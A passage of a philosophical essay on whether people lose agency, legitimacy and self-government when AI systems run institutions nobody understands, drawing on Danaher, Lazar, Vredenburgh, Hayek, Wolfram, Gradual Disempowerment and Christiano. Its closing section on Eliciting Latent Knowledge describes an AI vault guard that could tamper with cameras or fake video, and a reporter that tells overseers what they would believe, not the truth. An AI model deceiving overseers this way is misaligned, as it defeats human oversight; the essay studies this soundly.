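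The premise is easier to defend if the master is human. Lazar's example is COMPAS, a secret, privately owned program that American courts use in decisions about detaining people before trial. The chief executive of the company that owns it could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling the engineers to adopt a different understanding of fairness. Nobody had that kind of influence over bail before, except through legislation or the courts.

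Bales's sense of "domination" is narrower than the republican one, because it requires AI systems to exercise their power. A master who never gave an order would dominate in the republican sense but not in Bales's. The city's planning system dominates in both senses, because it uses its power to close tram lines.

### Decisions nobody can follow

A government's decisions can be good and still lack the legitimacy that gives it the right to impose them. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the legal scholar John Danaher asked whether government by algorithm could be legitimate. By "algocracy" he meant a system in which computer programs organise the information behind public decisions and so shape how people can take part in them. He set aside the worry that such systems collect people's data in secret, and worried instead that people cannot follow how the systems reach their results.

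Danaher's model was an argument by the philosopher David Estlund about rule by experts. If good results are what make a government legitimate, and some people know better than others how to get them, then those people should apparently rule. Estlund thought this could not be right, because people must be able to grasp the reasons for decisions that bind them. Danaher argued that algorithms raise the same problem, and probably in a worse form:

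1. A legitimate procedure for public decisions must allow people to take part in it and to understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both.
3. So that reliance threatens legitimacy.

Someone who thinks only results matter will reject the first premise and see nothing wrong in the ideal city. Danaher replies that such a person might have to accept a court that treated witnesses cruelly whenever cruelty produced more accurate verdicts. But he wants results to count as well as procedure, since a respectful procedure can lead to terrible decisions.

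Danaher uses an Amazon warehouse to show how people can lose their understanding of a system. People used to shelve books with books and toys with toys. Amazon's software assigns each item to wherever there is space and records its barcode, which saves space and speeds up orders. The workers know what the system is for and roughly how it works, but they can't find anything without it. Danaher fears that a series of sensible improvements will make public decisions similarly hard for people to follow.

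Danaher uses the example of a program that picks out likely tax evaders to discuss how much people would have to understand. He says citizens must be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses, though not in very fine detail, and that just knowing what the program does isn't enough. By that standard, the city's residents need more than an assurance that closing the tram line was for the best, but they don't need to read several thousand pages about it.

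Danaher thought such understanding was possible in principle but very hard to achieve in practice. Companies and agencies keep their programs secret, machine learning produces rules that even its programmers often cannot explain, and each new program is built on top of many others. He also recognised that these systems could bring large benefits, including better tax collection, more efficient electricity grids and perhaps less biased policing. So he treated the loss of understanding as something to weigh against those benefits, and was reluctant to recommend getting rid of the systems.

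Lazar asks for something slightly different, which he calls publicity. He thinks the people who authorise power must be able to tell whether those who hold it had the right to it and are using it properly. He imagines a town that appoints a thousand litter constables by secret lottery and keeps no record of who they are. The next day one of them orders you to pick up some litter. She can't prove that she is a constable, and Lazar thinks the town has failed to give her any authority over you.

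Lazar's publicity requirement is met if a reasonably competent citizen could get an explanation of how a system decides, even if nobody explains every decision to every citizen. For sensitive matters, such as military ones, the explanation can go to elected representatives instead. It should cover which rules the system applies, what evidence it uses, whether it treats like cases alike, and who authorised it. He believed engineers could already provide this for existing systems if governments and companies took the duty seriously. It is much more doubtful that anyone could provide it for a city that no institution understands.

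Publicity also matters to Lazar because he values collective self-determination. He imagines someone who bases every decision on a horoscope and, by chance, does very well. A second person makes the same choices but understands why they are right. Lazar thinks the first person is less self-determining, and that the same is true of a community that has no idea why those acting for it decide as they do.

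I think the horoscope comparison depends partly on the words "by chance". The city's systems succeed because they are good at what they do, so its residents are more like a patient with an excellent doctor than the believer in horoscopes. Lazar discusses a patient who prefers a treatment that works better to one that doctors can explain. He replies that doctors can test treatments in trials, that patients have good reason to trust them, and that both want the same thing. These conditions often don't hold in government, so his reply is a good one for most real governments. In the ideal city, though, the systems deserve trust and serve the residents' goals, so Lazar has to rest his case on equality and self-determination alone.

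*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) challenges Danaher more directly. According to the paper, opacity makes a government illegitimate only because an opaque government ends up violating the public's rights and its own obligations, and algorithms don't seem to have such obligations in the relevant sense. Standards designed for human rulers therefore apply to algorithms with less force, and critics of algocracy need another ground for their objection. One possible ground is that the people who install an algorithm still have obligations, and may breach them by handing public decisions to something nobody can question.

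This loss is closest to what Bales calls disenfranchisement, though his term refers to the future of humanity and this loss can happen in a single city. The residents could still vote, but they would have lost their part in the decisions that voting is supposed to influence.

### A just society that nobody can explain

In *Freedom at Work* (2022), Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, offers a thought experiment very like the ideal city. You live in an unjust society, and an oracle who is never wrong tells you that it will be just within five years. Five years later, after sweeping changes, you know that your society is just, but you don't know why. Justice came about through a central algorithm that distributes benefits and burdens, administers the laws, and is too complex for anyone but an oracle to understand. Vredenburgh expects many people to feel that something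 is still wrong with this society.

Her explanation comes from Hegel, who thought that freedom includes being at home in one's society. Part of this depends on whether the institutions actually secure people's freedom. The other part depends on whether people can see their institutions for what they are and respond accordingly, by supporting good ones and opposing bad ones. Vredenburgh calls this response a "practical orientation". People who cannot form one because they cannot grasp what their society is like are alienated from it, even if it is a good society:

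1. To be fully free, people must be able to take a fitting attitude towards the institutions that shape their lives, for reasons they can grasp.
2. They can do this only if they understand what makes those institutions good or bad.
3. So people whose institutions nobody can explain are not fully free, even if the institutions are just.

On this account, understanding is part of being free in a society, rather than a means to something else, such as the ability to appeal against a decision.

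Vredenburgh gives two reasons why the oracle's word isn't enough. First, an attitude based on reasons you can state is your own in a way that one based on luck or habit is not. Second, a bare fact is a poor guide to what to do next. A teacher's job description never covers everything that happens in a classroom, so she has to fill the gaps from her sense of what the school is for. If she knows only that the school system is just, she cannot tell which exceptions would serve its purpose and which would defeat it. A housing officer in the city has the same problem when he meets a family that fits none of the planning system's categories.

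This second answer seems stronger to me, because it describes something that residents would lack every day at work. Vredenburgh's comparison with false friendship is less helpful, since it supports having true beliefs about one's society more than being able to explain it. If someone pretends to be your friend for personal gain, it is better to know than to be pleasantly deceived. But nobody has deceived the people in her story, who correctly believe that their society is just.

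Vredenburgh's demands are also fairly modest. She asks that explanations be available, but thinks requiring everyone to understand them would be too much. These explanations cover what an institution does and why that is good or bad. A student can understand that compulsory schooling gives children a fairer start without knowing how the timetable works. Vredenburgh thinks workers lack such explanations more because they are isolated and controlled than because of technical opacity. Still, a summary of *Freedom at Work* calls explanations "morally weighty, even in the face of claims of fairness".

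None of Bales's three forms fits this loss well. Someone could keep her vote, her job and every power she now has and still be alienated in Vredenburgh's sense if she did not understand the society in which she uses them.

### Losing agency without noticing

The residents in these arguments could at least notice that something was missing, but Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that people might not notice a loss of agency. They argue that AI systems could cause this loss by doing exactly what people intend, so they worry about what happens if intent alignment succeeds, as well as about the failure that Christiano feared.

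Mitelut and colleagues start from the fact that human intentions are not fixed. Family, culture and biology shape what people want, and AI systems increasingly will too. A system that has to satisfy people's wishes can therefore either fulfil them or change them into wishes that are easier to fulfil. They argue that reducing people's agency eventually becomes the simplest way to meet this objective, even for a system that is not seeking power. A city's planning system, for example, might suggest places to live and leave out those a resident seems unlikely to choose. Her list could get shorter each year until she wanted only what was on it.

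To see whether this could happen, they simulated simple learning agents that took recommendations from truthful, non-coercive systems aligned with their intentions. Small random biases could grow over repeated interactions. Systems that could affect the agents' values could change those values drastically, even with a tenth to a hundredth of the influence that other sources had. This shows that honest, obedient systems could erode agency in principle, but it is weak evidence of how fast that would happen to people, who have friends, habits and a dislike of being told what to value. The researchers suggest a hard limit on how far AI systems may influence values.

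For Mitelut and colleagues, agency is the capacity to be an effective actor in the world, which requires being able to predict the effects of one's actions as well as being able to change things. Their formal definition of an agency-preserving interaction depends on the agency people will have later, not on whether the system did what they intended. They therefore want developers to make preserving agency a separate, primary goal that a system cannot trade away for other benefits people ask for.

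This account of agency includes prediction, so it nearly makes incomprehensibility a loss of agency by definition. The researchers say that people living among superhuman AI systems will necessarily lose the ability to predict the effects of those systems' actions, and ask whether such people would still be agents. I think the answer depends on how much of a person's life depends on the systems. A gardener can know what will happen if she waters her beans without foreseeing what the banks' software will do.

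They also suggest that an AI system pre-empts someone's agency if it can predict her choices accurately enough, perhaps more than 30 per cent of the time. That test seems to count far too many cases as pre-emption. A waiter who can guess a regular customer's order nine times out of ten hasn't taken the choice away from him. Yudkowsky's AI, by contrast, used its prediction of the woman's earnings to settle what she would end up with.

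Their point about the feeling of agency is more persuasive. People can be wrong about being in control, and AI systems could come to cause more and more of what people do while people still believed they were deciding for themselves. If so, a survey that found the city's residents feeling fully in charge of their lives would be weak evidence that they were.

They think AI systems, rather than people, will increasingly have to judge whether people's agency is intact. This makes their proposal awkward, because a resident would depend on a system she couldn't check to tell her whether she was still free. The proposal might preserve the range of things people can do, but Lazar would want to know who had authorised AI systems to make that judgment.

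### Incomprehensibility or unaccountable power?

The complaint that nobody understands the city is easily confused with the complaint that nobody can hold its rulers to account. Changing one feature of the city at a time helps to separate the two.

In the first case, a governor for life runs the city. She decides as well as the AI systems did and explains every decision in a page anyone can follow, but no one can remove her. The republican complaint applies fully to her. Danaher and Lazar would object too, because the residents have no part in her decisions and never authorised her. Vredenburgh's argument no longer applies, because the residents understand their government well enough to take a fitting attitude towards it, which might be to oppose it.

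If the AI systems came back, as baffling as before, but the residents could replace them at any election, the republican complaint would mostly disappear, while Vredenburgh's would return completely. Danaher's and Lazar's would remain in part, because voters who cannot tell how a system is using its power don't know when to replace it.

So hers is the only one of the four arguments that is simply about incomprehensibility. The republican argument is about unaccountable power, and the argument from legitimacy is about both. A resident can lose authorship under either the governor or the AI systems, if her choices stop making a difference or she can no longer tell what difference they will make, so the argument from authorship isn't specific to either complaint.

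### A life of one's own in a world one does not understand

One objection is that people can direct their own lives without understanding their world. A resident of the city can raise children, learn the cello, and quarrel and reconcile with her sister. Her choices shape how these things go, and she can make them without knowing why the tram line closed.

In *David Udell's Shortform*, a thread of short online posts, Udell takes a meaningful life to involve doing something of practical significance in the world, beyond having pleasant experiences. If being significant in one's own "local patch of posthuman culture" counts, he thinks there could be plenty of meaning. But he thinks something would still be lost. An AI system might leave some mathematics for people to explore, but a discovery is hardly pioneering if the system had to take care not to spoil it. Yudkowsky is similarly scornful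 of roles that a Mind hands out to make people feel needed.

Authorship would probably survive best where it matters which people are involved. Someone who wants an apology from her sister would have no use for a better one written by an AI system. Authorship would survive less well in work that people value mainly because somebody has to do it.

The usual reply is that a rich private life protects personal choice but not collective self-government. People can only decide together where the trams run, what the schools teach or how far the city expands, and in this city they can no longer do so.

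It is hard to say how much the resident with the cello would lose. In a large city one vote changes almost nothing even now, so she would not give up much influence. If Lazar is right, she would lose her standing as one of the equals to whom the powerful must answer, which she may or may not miss if her life is going well. Lazar grants that communities have often been subject to forces they neither control nor understand. He claims only that choosing to rely on opaque processes leaves them less self-determining than they would otherwise be. The size of the loss therefore depends on how far people governed themselves before the AI systems arrived.

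## The view that nobody ever understood or steered the world

On the third view, people have little self-government to lose, because nobody understands the economy that feeds them and nobody chose the course of history. The city's residents, who can't explain why the tram line closed, are in the same position as their grandparents, who bought bread without being able to explain its price.

People who hold this view claim that nobody has ever understood the world and that nobody has ever steered it. The evidence for the first claim is much better.

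### The price of tin

Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued against economists who thought a central authority could plan a whole economy. Such an authority would need facts that nobody has in one place. A shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty this week, an estate agent knows which houses have just come up for sale, and somebody in a factory knows that a machine is idle. Little of this gets into statistics, because statisticians must group together things that differ in place and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences.

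People nevertheless use this scattered knowledge every day through prices. In Hayek's example, someone finds a new use for tin, or a source of tin fails. The few people who know about it shift resources in response, and the price of tin rises. Manufacturers then use less tin or switch to substitutes. The substitutes become scarcer, so the people who use those look for other materials too. Eventually tens of thousands of people are using less tin, although perhaps only a handful know why. The rest don't need to know whether demand rose or supply fell. They only need to watch a few prices, as an engineer watches a few dials.

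Hayek called the price system a marvel. He thought people would have counted it among the greatest triumphs of the human mind if somebody had designed it. Instead, people stumbled on it without understanding it, much as they did with language and most of their culture. The lesson he drew contradicts the fear of an incomprehensible world. He thought that no single mind can control very much, so a society that wants to make fuller use of its resources has to find ways of managing without conscious control.

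The city's residents might be in the same position as the users of tin. A resident can decide to move house because her journey now takes forty minutes and flats near her office have become cheaper, without reading several thousand pages about the harbour line.

The example is less helpful about steering. When tin runs short, almost everyone would broadly agree that people should use less of it where they need it least, and prices bring that about very well. But nobody can learn from the price of tin whether a town should allow a mine next to its school, and people who care about that go to a council or a court.

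### How a zipper works

The users of tin at least knew that they didn't know why it had become expensive. People often don't realise how little they understand, even about things they use every day.

The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil showed this in a 2002 experiment, which *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the same effect, describes in detail. Participants learned to rate their understanding on a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, and wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them. Finally, they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

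Participants thought they understood less after trying to explain than before. Psychologists call their initial overestimate the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as the names of capital cities. Researchers have found it in experts, novices and children. *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) tested for the illusion in two studies, each with 48 children from kindergarten, second grade and fourth grade.

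People seem to be fairly good at judging which procedures they can carry out, but poor at judging which mechanisms they can explain. This difference fits the deflationary view, because being able to do things is enough for most of daily life.

Feeling powerful doesn't seem to change the illusion much. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) reports three preregistered studies, with 607 participants, that either manipulated people's power or measured how powerful they felt. Power made people more confident in general but had only a small effect on the illusion. People in charge of a system probably overrate their understanding of it about as much as anyone else does.

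However, the drop in ratings is an imperfect measure of ignorance. In three further preregistered studies, *Broad effects of shallow understanding* found that people who tried to explain how a zipper works then reported knowing less about how snow forms. If they had only discovered gaps in their knowledge of zippers, their rating for snow should not have changed. Perhaps trying to explain anything makes people more modest about what they know.

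These experiments test people one at a time, which matters more for the city. Most people can't explain how a zipper works, but someone at the zipper factory can. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) described laypeople's explanations as coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, and suggested that scientists may not be so different. He thought science works anyway because of how scientists learn to use the understanding that exists. A biologist who couldn't build a microscope can still rely on people who can, but in an incomprehensible world, relying on others wouldn't eventually lead to someone who understands.

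AI could also make the illusion worse. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may think they know what they can easily get from a search engine or an AI system, and mistake a shallow answer for a deep one. This is a prediction with little direct evidence, but it is easy to imagine in the city. If the planning system had sent the council one friendly page about the tram line, the councillors might have gone home believing they understood.

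### Who was steering?

In *Are We Losing Control?*, the engineer Edward Lee (2021) argues that nobody was steering the world either. He asks who "we" are when people worry that we might lose control of technology, and he thinks it is absurd to imagine 7.8 billion people collectively controlling anything. He compares such control to driving a car on roads that change with every turn the driver takes.

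For most of his forty years writing software, Lee thought of his programs as his own creations. He came to think that the available tools and programming languages had shaped them more than his own decisions had, and that users then determined which programs survived. He compares his earlier belief, which he calls "digital creationism", to taking personal credit for a bag of groceries when farmers, car makers and a whole economy had helped to get it home.

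Lee instead proposes that technology develops through a kind of evolution, and borrows an example from the French philosopher Alain. Boatbuilders in Brittany copied existing boats. Nobody copied a badly made boat, because it sank after a voyage or two. In that sense, the sea shaped the boats' design. Lee thinks engineers similarly introduce variations without deciding which ones spread. Teenagers may have done more than engineers to make Facebook what it is, and Facebook also changed the teenagers. He concludes that "we never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have". In a later chapter, *Are We In Control?* (2024), he adds that good outcomes wouldn't be assured even if every deliberate design decision were ethical.

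Lee doesn't quite believe his own conclusion. He says that people can nudge the process through incentives, penalties and public education, and that gentle nudging can turn even a supertanker. But someone who can turn a supertanker is steering it, if slowly. If the process stopped responding to nudges, or if AI systems did all the nudging, people would lose influence that, by his account, they have now.

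Chin and colleagues usefully ask who is in control and at what level. Humanity as a whole has probably never set a goal for technology in general and reliably achieved it. People have done better with narrower goals. The campaign to eradicate smallpox succeeded, though most people who gave or received the vaccine could not have explained how it worked.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, made a gloomier version of the claim in a comment on Christiano's 2019 post. He asked whether the scenario in which measurable goals win out was a future catastrophe or just a description of current events. He thought the problem had been quite bad before machine learning and that existing systems were making it much worse. He also thought civilisation had little ability left to get anything that people couldn't measure quickly, and asked what to do next if the scenario had already happened.

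This attitude is very different from Lee's. If people have already lost much of their ability to steer, an incomprehensible future would take away less, but only because the present is worse than most people suppose. It would also be odd to treat the damage so far as a reason not to mind more, since a town that has lost half its trees to disease usually takes better care of the rest.

### Living beside AI systems as people live beside the weather

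The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram accepts in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* (2023) that the future will be incomprehensible, but argues that people have always lived with something similar.

Wolfram argues that many processes can't be predicted without following every step. An astronomer can work out where a planet will be in a century without tracking it through every day in between. But even a tiny program that applies simple rules over and over can behave so intricately that the only way to find out what it will do is to run it. Wolfram calls this *computational irreducibility*. He thinks it occurs because such a process is already carrying out a computation as sophisticated as anything a brain or a computer could use to predict it, so neither can reach the result sooner.

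If AI systems work like this, looking inside one won't give a simple explanation of why it did something, and no one could write rules that guarantee it will never do anything bad. Engineers could avoid these limits only by building systems that don't use the full power of computation.

Wolfram therefore expects a "civilization of AIs" that runs much of the world in ways people can't readily understand. He expects things to just happen, as they do with the weather. People will be able to predict some features, perhaps with something closer to psychology than to physics, but they will still be surprised by the AI equivalent of a hurricane or an ice age. He thinks all people can really do is build up their own civilisation so that the surprises don't fundamentally matter. The city, for example, might keep spare buses in case the planning system does something strange.

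He also sees where the comparison is weakest. Humans and their ancestors have evolved alongside nature for billions of years and have senses and habits suited to it, but they would have to adapt to AI systems from scratch. He adds that nature seems to be in some kind of equilibrium, which a few centralised AI systems might not be, though he expects a balance among many systems eventually. Once AI systems run everything by a fixed set of principles, he doubts that people could patch those principles the way legislators and judges patch the law.

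This depends partly on how far irreducibility applies to actual AI systems. Wolfram thought that ChatGPT was doing mostly "shallow" computation, so his argument is about systems that make fuller use of what computers can do. Even if people couldn't predict every detail of those systems, they could still know quite a lot about them. In the same way, people know that January will be colder than July, even though they can't say whether it will rain on a given day next year.

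A more serious objection to Wolfram's comparison is that people never ran the weather, so they lost no control by living with it. They do at present run banks, schools and planning offices, however badly. The comparison gives good reason to think that people can live well in surroundings they can't predict, but it doesn't show that they lose nothing when they can no longer run these institutions.

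The number of unpredictable things also matters. People have long used tools that nobody could explain, learning what each one does by trying it. Such trials are much less informative when thousands of these tools interact, because each may work well alone but cause trouble when combined with the others, as automated trading programs did in the American stock market's "flash crash" of 2010.

### What kept societies working for people

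The deflationary view may leave out why Alain's boats were good for sailors, which is that a bad boat took its crew down with it. If boats sailed themselves, the sea would still sink the unseaworthy ones, but a boat with no room for a bunk or a stove would do just as well.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes an argument of this kind about whole societies, and it is the strongest reply to the deflationary view. The paper claims that even if nobody ever understood or directed the world, economies, cultures and states still gave people roughly what they wanted, for two reasons. People influenced these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Less obviously, none of the systems could run without people. Kulveit and colleagues think it is hard to see how much this second influence matters, because nobody has ever lived without it.

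"Gradual Disempowerment" uses "aligned" for a society that satisfies what people want, without claiming that existing societies do so completely or justly. Terrible regimes have seized property, abolished rights and committed genocide. But those regimes still needed people, so people kept some influence, and a system that failed to meet basic needs would eventually collapse. If AI systems did the work instead, that limit might disappear.

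The economy shows the mechanism most clearly. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and around 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century. So most of the economy consists of people making things for other people. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas find it worth their while to supply it, and she has money mainly because other people find her work useful. If AI systems did nearly all the work, that income would by default go elsewhere, and firms would have less reason to supply what she wants.

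Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to hand work over to AI systems without anyone wanting the result. A company that insisted on close human oversight would fall behind one that didn't. Training a person takes years, while a company can copy an AI system for the cost of running it. Employers also have to pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers, but face few similar requirements for AI systems. Students and firms may stop investing in skills they expect AI systems to take over, which would make those jobs more likely to be taken over.

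People's deliberate influence would weaken at the same time. The city's tram drivers could once have refused to drive until the council reopened the harbour line, but a strike like that is impossible now that the trams are driverless.

States have so far needed their citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, so a government that ignored them risked losing revenue and obedience. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state which lived mainly on taxes from AI profits would have little incentive to ensure its citizens were represented. Citizens might still vote, but the officials they elected would depend on them for much less.

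Culture has always needed people to repeat its songs, jokes and moral ideas. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to offer competitive alternatives to people in art and even companionship. Ideas could then spread because machines produce them cheaply and in enormous numbers, whether or not those ideas do people any good. If someone's closest confidant is an AI system, her neighbours will have less influence on what she believes.

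Kulveit and colleagues argue that the pressures on one of these systems spread to the others, which would make it harder to use one to rescue another, for instance by passing laws to protect human jobs. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that profit on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which brings laws that let them replace more workers. Governments could use AI to influence culture and behaviour more than ever before, which would make it harder for people to organise against them. All of this could happen without anyone planning it or any AI system seeking power.

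The result could be comfortable for a long time. In what Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*, people have more money than before, perhaps from investments or a basic income, but their share of economic influence shrinks. In *absolute disempowerment*, people can no longer afford land, energy or food, because AI systems use these resources more profitably. The researchers think disempowerment could plausibly end in human extinction, and that no one has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it.

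Christiano's 2019 post offers a related answer to people who say that nobody was ever steering. He can admit that human thinking and talking steered society poorly, because even a weak influence can shape a great deal when no other kind of reasoning can steer at all. He fears what will happen now that another kind might. A commenter replied that his scenario seemed to assume that human reasoning would stay as it is, while people might well use AI systems to improve it. The question remains whether they could improve it fast enough.

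### Does it matter whether societies need people?

The argument depends heavily on human work becoming unnecessary, and people have wrongly expected that before. According to census figures Wolfram collected, just over half of American jobs in 1850 were in agriculture, and now only a few per cent are. New occupations replaced the farm jobs, and large changes usually took decades. Wolfram expects that people will still be needed to decide what is worth doing.

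Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does arithmetic but still needs someone who knows which sum to do. AI systems could take over that judgment as well, leaving no higher-level work for the displaced clerk to move into. This is a good reason not to rely on the history of farming, though it doesn't show that AI systems will replace people in nearly everything. Wolfram's argument is also less reassuring than it sounds, because even if only humans can say what is worth doing, nobody has to listen to them or pay them for saying it.

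Retired people are a harder case for the argument. They do no paid work, yet in many democracies politicians take great care not to offend them. This suggests that votes, savings and legal rights can protect people whose labour nobody needs. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in societies that still depend on other people's work, and that most earned their claims on those societies by working. That's a reasonable answer, but neither view can be tested cleanly, because there has never been a country in which almost everyone was retired.

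It is also unclear why an economy would stop serving human wants if every AI system did what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues imagine nearly all economic activity eventually going into vast computing facilities and calculations "directed toward human-irrelevant goals". But somebody would have to own the facilities, and if the owners were people, they would presumably want something for their money. The danger would then be that a few owners had all the influence, which is bad but much more familiar.

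The most likely explanation is competition. Firms that pay out profits for their owners to spend will grow more slowly than firms that put everything into more computers, so the second kind could eventually own almost everything. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI labour may be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee, and that some AI systems might effectively own themselves. This is plausible, but it requires governments to go a long time without taxing or restraining such firms. The argument therefore depends on the claim that states would be captured too, which is harder to establish than the claim that companies would replace their workers.

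These objections don't restore the simple version of the deflationary view. Someone can think that Kulveit and colleagues exaggerate the danger and still agree that institutions have attended to people partly because they needed their work. Hayek's argument supports this. He opposed central control because ordinary people know their own circumstances, and others can use that knowledge only by leaving the decisions to them or getting their "active coöperation". Nobody was in charge of the society he described, but people throughout it made decisions about their own affairs.

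If AI systems ran the entire tin market, a flooded mine would still raise the price and every factory would economise, as Hayek described, without anyone needing to know about the flood. The deflationary case seems right to that extent, since the market never depended on anyone understanding the whole of it. But in 1945 much of the tin went into cans of food, because people wanted to eat and had wages to spend. We can't tell from Hayek's example whether tin would still go into food cans if people neither did the work nor had much to spend, because all the participants in his example were people.

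## The view that people can steer through AI systems they do not understand

On the fourth view, people could keep a say in a world they can't follow by delegating most decisions to AI systems, telling the systems what to aim for, and judging the results. For example, a tin market in which machines did all the buying and selling might still supply tin for food cans if the machines worked for people who wanted to eat.

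People already direct experts whose work they can't follow. A singer with a tumour in her throat may tell her surgeon that she would rather risk the cancer coming back than lose her voice. She can't check the surgeon's technique, but she chooses which operation to have, and afterwards she knows whether she can sing. Shareholders who know no geology can dismiss the directors of an oil company that keeps drilling dry wells. Many voters who couldn't draft a pensions law can tell when a pension is too small to live on.

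AI advisers could extend this reach to decisions that no human expert understands. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Christiano imagined an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an argument about physics that people can't understand. People can approve the design and see whether it has good consequences, or refuse it because they don't understand it. If they always refuse, they permanently rule out much of what AI could do for them. People who hold the fourth view want a way to approve such designs without doing so blindly. Chin and colleagues allow for this, since they think humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems.

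### Would AI make people better at steering?

Richard Ngo, who doubted that capable systems would favour measurable goals, also argued in 2021 that powerful AI should make people better at steering. He argued that new technologies usually do much more good than harm. Search engines help people find information, automatic translation lets them work with strangers abroad, and better analysis could help economic policymakers. He pointed out that Google's search engine mostly optimises things that are easy to measure, and people still have far better access to information than they had before it.

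Ngo also thought an automated economy might be easier to understand than the present one, in which planners can't see many important quantities. Hayek's shipper doesn't tell others that a steamer is sailing half empty, but an automated port would record it. People could find parts of the economy confusing and still be able to steer it. They would lose that ability only if they understood so little that they couldn't notice a disaster. If they did notice one, Ngo expected unprecedented support for stopping it, though he admitted that people often fail to stop harmful uses of technology.

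Christiano agreed that AI could help people steer, and that people might benefit enormously. But he worried about their influence relative to that of AI systems, which would benefit as much as people from better forecasts and search engines.

Both men could be right, as a made-up example shows. The residents' influence over the city starts at 1, and the influence of AI systems pursuing other goals starts at 0.1. Better tools then raise the residents' influence to 3, while the other systems' influence grows to 30. The residents are three times as effective as they were, but their share of the total influence has fallen from about 91 per cent to about 9 per cent.

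Ngo objected that someone could have written the same warning a few centuries ago about human muscles losing out to machines. Christiano replied that physical power serves any long-term goal about equally well, as a digger can dig the foundations of a hospital or a casino, but automated reasoning may suit some goals much better than others, particularly those that resemble the goals developers use in training. Ngo still wanted a reason to think the harms would outweigh the benefits. Christiano said he hadn't tried to weigh them and was only describing how the future could go in a direction people wouldn't like.

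If the other systems worked faithfully for the residents, their influence would belong to the residents too, and the falling share and the figure of 9 per cent would mean very little. But people may find it hard to tell whether the systems are working for them. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, Christiano pictured a very rich person who has delegated everything and, on paper, still owns it all. She gives instructions to her subordinates, but nothing ever seems to happen, and she can't find out what is going on or whom to hold accountable.

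### Copying a rival's strategy

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) supposes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous one that would gain them a similar amount of "flexible influence". Flexible influence means resources, such as money, that are useful for almost any goal. Christiano borrowed the idea from a proof that the second player in some two-player games has no guaranteed way to win. If she had one, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy himself, and they can't both win.

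If the assumption holds, people don't need to understand the strategy or know yet what they want. Suppose a company run by AI systems for their own purposes starts buying up the city's harbour. The residents may have no idea what the land will be worth in thirty years or what they would do with it. Their own AI system could bid just as shrewdly, hold the land, and ask them later.

Christiano offered this as an assumption to use in other arguments and described various ways it could fail. It fails if people have no aligned AI as capable as the rival's, because they can't carry out on their own a strategy they couldn't have thought of. It also weakens if people care less about the distant future than the rival does. For example, residents who spend half the land fund on today's pensions will later own less of the harbour than a company that saves everything.

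Christiano thought people's interest in the present might lose them some influence once, but wouldn't change the contest after that. Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, found this too glib. If people would wish, on reflection, that they had cared more about the long term, even a single loss of influence could deprive them of much of what they would come to value.

In the comments, Christiano added that people might give their resources to some unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, even after researchers had learned how to align AI systems. Steering through AI systems also requires that protecting people take up little of the systems' effort. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) assumes that an AI system can keep people safe and fairly happy while it gathers influence for them. If defending a city's water supply took up most of the system's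 effort, a rival with nobody to protect would gain influence faster.

Wei Dai also objected that a system that respects its user's present wishes will respect her mistakes too, which can include failing to see the point of a subtle strategy. If the council rejects every harbour bid it can't understand, its system can't copy a rival whose bids nobody can understand.

Christiano replied that he meant something like making money and ensuring that the user stays in control of it, rather than a wish as specific as starting a car company. The system should go by what she would prefer on reflection. Wei Dai suspected that Christiano meant narrow wishes when he argued that such a system was safe, and broad ones when he argued that it could compete. Christiano answered that the narrow wishes in his earlier writing applied to one step in building the system, not to the finished product.

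A commenter, riceissa, suggested distinguishing plans that people can understand from plans that they can evaluate with AI help. Wei Dai took evaluating a plan to mean taking part in a procedure that scores it, perhaps without ever understanding why it is good. On the fourth view, the council only has to evaluate plans in this sense, provided the AI systems that help score them are honest.

### Asking the system what it knows

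Christiano and his co-authors wanted to make AI systems report honestly on things that people can't see. In their example, a vault that protects a diamond has so many sensors and moving parts that only an AI system can operate it. The system predicts what the vault's camera would show after each possible sequence of actions, people judge which of these videos look good, and the system takes the actions that lead to one of them. But some sequences would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look just as good.

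More cameras would help protect a diamond from the AI system that guards it, but Christiano and colleagues thought it unnecessarily dangerous to keep adding sensors. They preferred to ask the system. If it can predict what a tampered camera will show, it must in some sense know about the tampering. So they would train an extra part, the "reporter", to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People would have to understand the reporter's answers, but they would not have to understand the system's plan.

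Developers can train the reporter only on cases where people already know the right answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those. A *direct translator* puts what the system has worked out into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that.

| What happens to the diamond | What a viewer would believe | Direct translator | Human simulator |
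|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches it | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes it in full view | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | Safe | Stolen | Safe |

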